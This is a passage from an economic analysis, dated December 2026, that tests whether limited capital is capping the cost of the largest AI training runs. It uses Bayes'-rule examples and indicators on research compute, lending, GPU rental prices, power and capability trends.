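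4. Investors or lenders have refused to pay for a larger run, or developers have tried larger runs that failed to earn back their cost.

If the cost of the largest training runs grew 1.3-fold a year, it would rise 2.2-fold in three years. Estimates could be off by a factor of 2.5, so outsiders couldn't reliably distinguish that rise from no growth. Growth of 1.7-fold a year, about the rate at which world spending on AI chips is rising, would multiply the cost by 4.9 over the same period and be much easier to detect.

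The test uses three years because a two-year rule would already have failed. Between March 2023 and March 2025, the highest cost in Epoch AI's table rose only from $40 million to $50 million, but four months later Grok 4 raised it tenfold. Three years is also long enough to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, so developers would have had time to respond to a shortage of space.

The condition on research compute makes the test strict. A developer that stops enlarging its runs because experiments earn more per dollar has arguably reached a return limit on single runs. The test wouldn't confirm that limit, because the developer couldn't be distinguished from a company that had found a better method. The test is for the stronger claim that capital is holding back AI research as a whole.

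One bad model is not enough to meet the fourth condition. GPT-4.5 would probably have counted as a larger run that didn't justify its cost, and OpenAI still went on to train Astra. Similar failures at two developers would be much better evidence if neither went back to larger runs afterwards. Refused financing is harder to observe because companies rarely announce it. Outsiders would have to look for cancelled bond sales or deals that closed well below their planned size.

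#### The test for $100 billion

The same four conditions apply at $100 billion, but only after a $10 billion run has taken place. Otherwise, a plateau would be evidence for a lower ceiling. At 2.4-fold growth from Astra, a $100 billion run would arrive in summer 2032, a few months before the deadline at the end of that year.

Missing the 2032 deadline would be much weaker evidence of a capital ceiling than missing the one for $10 billion, because a run whose cost grew only as fast as world spending on chips would be about four years late even if investors did not limit its funding.

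The condition on chips and power is also harder to meet at this size. A 100-day run would need about 43 gigawatts, and by then the leading developers may already be using most of the world's AI chips. To confirm a capital ceiling, someone would have to show that chipmakers and power companies could have supplied the run and that nobody was willing to pay for it.

### A worked example in Bayes' rule

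Bayes' rule gives a way to update a belief without treating a missed deadline as proof:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if there is a ceiling ÷ chance of it if there is none)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance (an illustrative guess) of a capital ceiling below $10 billion. The odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43.

If no $3 billion run has appeared by the end of 2028, the person's odds that there is a ceiling rise from 0.43 to 0.43 × 0.8 ÷ 0.3 = 1.14, which is a probability of 53%. The 0.8 and 0.3 are the probabilities the person had given this outcome with and without a ceiling. The first is not higher because a $3 billion run could still fit under a ceiling.

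The person then learns that the leading developers' research compute tripled over the same period. They think this had a 20% chance of happening if there is a ceiling and a 70% chance if there isn't. The odds of a ceiling fall to 1.14 × 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.33, a probability of 25%. The missed run had raised the probability above 50%, but the growth in research compute brings it slightly below where it started.

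| Starting probability | After no $3 billion run by the end of 2028 | If research compute also tripled | If it did not triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 8% | 44% |
| 30% | 53% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 80% | 53% | 91% |

Two people who start with probabilities of 10% and 60% would still disagree after seeing both pieces of evidence. But each would end up close to their starting probability if research compute tripled, and far above it if it didn't. Research compute therefore deserves as much attention as the headline cost of a run.

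The 70% has to be the chance that research compute triples if there is no ceiling *and* no $3 billion run. Something other than a ceiling must then explain the missing run. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the reason is a physical shortage and a 75% chance that it is substitution or missing data. If research compute has a 25% chance of tripling in the first case and an 85% chance in the second, the overall chance is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.70.

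The 20% is easier to dispute, because it applies to a ceiling that holds back all research spending. Someone who also counts a limit on the returns from single runs as a ceiling might put the chance of tripling at 50%, because the developer could spend the money on experiments instead. The final probability would then be 45% instead of 25%. The two people should check that they mean the same thing by a ceiling before they argue about the evidence.

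An analyst can also easily count the same evidence twice. Ten articles about one stock-market fall are one observation, and if a lender becomes cautious because of that fall, its caution is only partly new evidence.

### The indicators in December 2026

In December 2026, the indicators fit substitution and a physical shortage better than a capital ceiling. The main evidence for a ceiling is the slow growth in the cost of the largest run, along with lenders' new caution.

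#### Runs and research compute

The record amortised cost of a training run has risen less than 1.2-fold a year since Grok 4, which is as slow as the first condition for a ceiling requires. But growth has to stay that slow for three years, so the condition can't be met before July 2028. A run costing more than about $1.1 billion before then would end the slow period.

OpenAI's next large run is the nearest test. If the company trained Astra's successor on the planned 400,000 GPUs for as long as it probably trained Astra, the run's amortised cost would be about $2.3 billion. It would reach $3 billion after about 140 days.

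Research compute is far from flat, which is enough to fail the confirmation test today. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to computing in 2026. If half of that goes to research, OpenAI's research compute budget has tripled in a year.

#### Lenders

Credit has become harder to get, especially for weaker borrowers. According to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026), some banks that had been competing to fund AI deals became reluctant in early November, even when a company such as Google or Anthropic backed the debt. The Nasdaq 100 had just lost $2.5 trillion of market value in a day.

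This is the most direct sign of a funding limit so far, but it is weak. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who described a change of only a few days and did not identify any lender. A finance lawyer told Reuters that debt investors' books were full and that they were reviewing how much more to lend this year, so some may lend again in January. Anthropic's record share sale later in November also showed that investors would still buy AI shares in a bad market.

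Banks can hit a limit even when they think a loan is sound, because they don't want too much exposure to one industry. At JPMorgan, the loan category that includes data centres has grown from 8% to 12% of commercial property lending in three years, and only apartment buildings account for more.

The price of credit has changed much less than its availability. According to a Bank of America analyst quoted by Reuters, the extra interest on ten-year bonds rose in 2026 by about 0.5 percentage points for the big cloud companies and about 0.2 points for strong industrial companies, so the remaining 0.3 points are specific to AI. If a developer borrowed the whole $160 billion needed to build data centres for a 100-day, $10 billion run, an extra 0.3 points would add about $130 million over the 100 days. That is 1.3% of the cost of the run, which is too little to make any developer cancel it.

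The comparison with industrial companies matters because interest rates have risen for everyone. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reports that the Federal Reserve recently raised rates and is expected to raise them again. A higher rate on an AI loan is evidence of doubts about AI only if it has risen more than other companies' rates.

Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, thinks lenders now ask only whether the borrower could repay even if the price of computing fell. Neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, often couldn't. Feeley quotes Elon Musk, who wrote that debt markets had almost entirely shut out companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, while SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt for GPUs. Musk has an interest in that view because he runs a company that competes with the neoclouds. Nebius, a neocloud,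 fits Musk's description only partly. Reuters reports that it dropped plans for a high-yield bond in October but got a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup the same month.

The leading developers do not look short of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before its share sale. The developers could still suffer indirectly if the neoclouds they rent from can't borrow to build data centres. Because data centres take time to build, the effect on the largest runs might not appear until 2028 or 2029.

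Debt sales and new loans in 2027 should show whether November's caution lasts. Goldman Sachs expects the big cloud companies to issue $420 billion of debt that year, up from $250 billion in 2026. If they fall far short of that and cancel planned sales, that would be good evidence of a funding limit. Lenders are due to have paid out about $24 billion of Anthropic's TPU loan by summer 2027, according to Epoch AI. They committed that money before the market fell, so a new loan of similar size and terms would be better evidence that funding is still available.

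#### Chips and power

GPU rental prices suggest a shortage of chips. SemiAnalysis described a surge in demand for GPUs in spring 2026, with memory prices rising too. Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% by May and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. If developers had been running out of money, rental prices should have fallen.

More recent prices point in the same direction, though the indexes differ on the level. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the prices paid at neoclouds with advertised prices. Sarı tracks posted prices for groups of chips.

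| Measure | Chip | Price per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prices (Sarı) | Newest generation | $5.45 in November | Up from $2.12 in October 2024 |
| Posted prices (Sarı) | H100 and similar | $1.60 in November | Up from $1.35 in October 2024 |
| Posted prices (Sarı) | Older chips | $1.06 in November | Down from $1.77 in October 2024 |
| Neocloud deals (EconoTimes) | H100 | $2.74 in mid-October | Not given |
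| Advertised prices (EconoTimes) | H100 | $3.53 in mid-October | Not given |
| Implied prices (EconoTimes) | B200 | $9.52 in late November | Up 4.7% in a week |
| Implied prices (EconoTimes) | B300 | $10.85 in late November | Down 5.7% in a week |

H100 prices in this table range from $1.60 to $3.53 an hour, so a threshold based on the price level would depend on the choice of index. Changes within one index are more useful, if the chips in it stay the same. The jump from $2.12 to $5.45 overstates the shortage because expensive new models, such as the B300, joined the group after October 2024. The smaller rise for the H100 group is better evidence. Its price rose 19% in two years, even though chips normally get cheaper as they age.

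Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) likewise reported in April that the big cloud companies could not meet demand, even with capital expenditure heading for nearly $700 billion. Some of that money was for capacity that would open later. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that its cloud suppliers may put their own computing needs first. Companies try to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning is only mild evidence, but it concerns getting chips rather than paying for them.

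Chip supply is nevertheless growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. By that estimate, Broadcom alone shipped eight times as many H100 equivalents in one quarter as OpenAI used to train Astra. The world has enough chips for a much larger run, but developers also want them for customers and experiments. The shortage raises the cost of using them for a run but doesn't make one impossible.

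Power scarcity is harder to measure, because there is no price index for data-centre sites with power connections. Feeley expects these sites to keep their value when neoclouds fail, and the chips in them to lose it, which would make sense if power were scarcer than chips. Reuters reports that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms raised the prospect of more oversight of data centres, and that analysts see a risk of construction delays or moratoriums. A moratorium would be a physical limit even if investors had plenty of money.

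#### Capability

Capability growth hasn't slowed along with growth in the cost of the largest runs. On Epoch AI's index, the best score was still rising 14 points a year in November 2026. A funding limit or a severe shortage should eventually slow that rise, while substitution and missing data wouldn't affect it. But existing chips can support progress for some time after money gets tight, so the continued rise is better evidence about the past two years than about the next two.

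### The most useful disclosure

The most useful new number would be the share of a developer's yearly computing bill spent on its largest run, including reinforcement learning. Without it, the top-down estimate for Anthropic's largest run in the first nine months of 2026 ranges from $170 million to $3.1 billion. If Anthropic said the share was 5%, the estimate would be about $950 million at the prices it paid. Converting that to amortised cost would add some uncertainty, but far less than the present 18-fold range.

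A developer could publish the share without revealing its price per chip-hour or the number of chips it used. Rivals would still learn roughly what the run cost, so the developer would still have a competitive reason to keep the share secret. Developers already disclose some of this information when it suits them, as OpenAI did with Astra's chip count.

The share spent on all research would be the best second number, because it would help to distinguish substitution from a capital ceiling. If the leading developers all published both shares every year, outsiders could check the cost of the largest run and the growth in research compute.

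The Bayesian example assumes a 30% chance of seeing no $3 billion run if there is no ceiling, which includes the chance that one happened in secret. If disclosure cut that figure to 20%, the same missed deadline would raise the probability of a ceiling from 30% to 63% instead of 53%. Google would need to publish chip-hours as well, because its accounts don't show Google DeepMind's computing separately.
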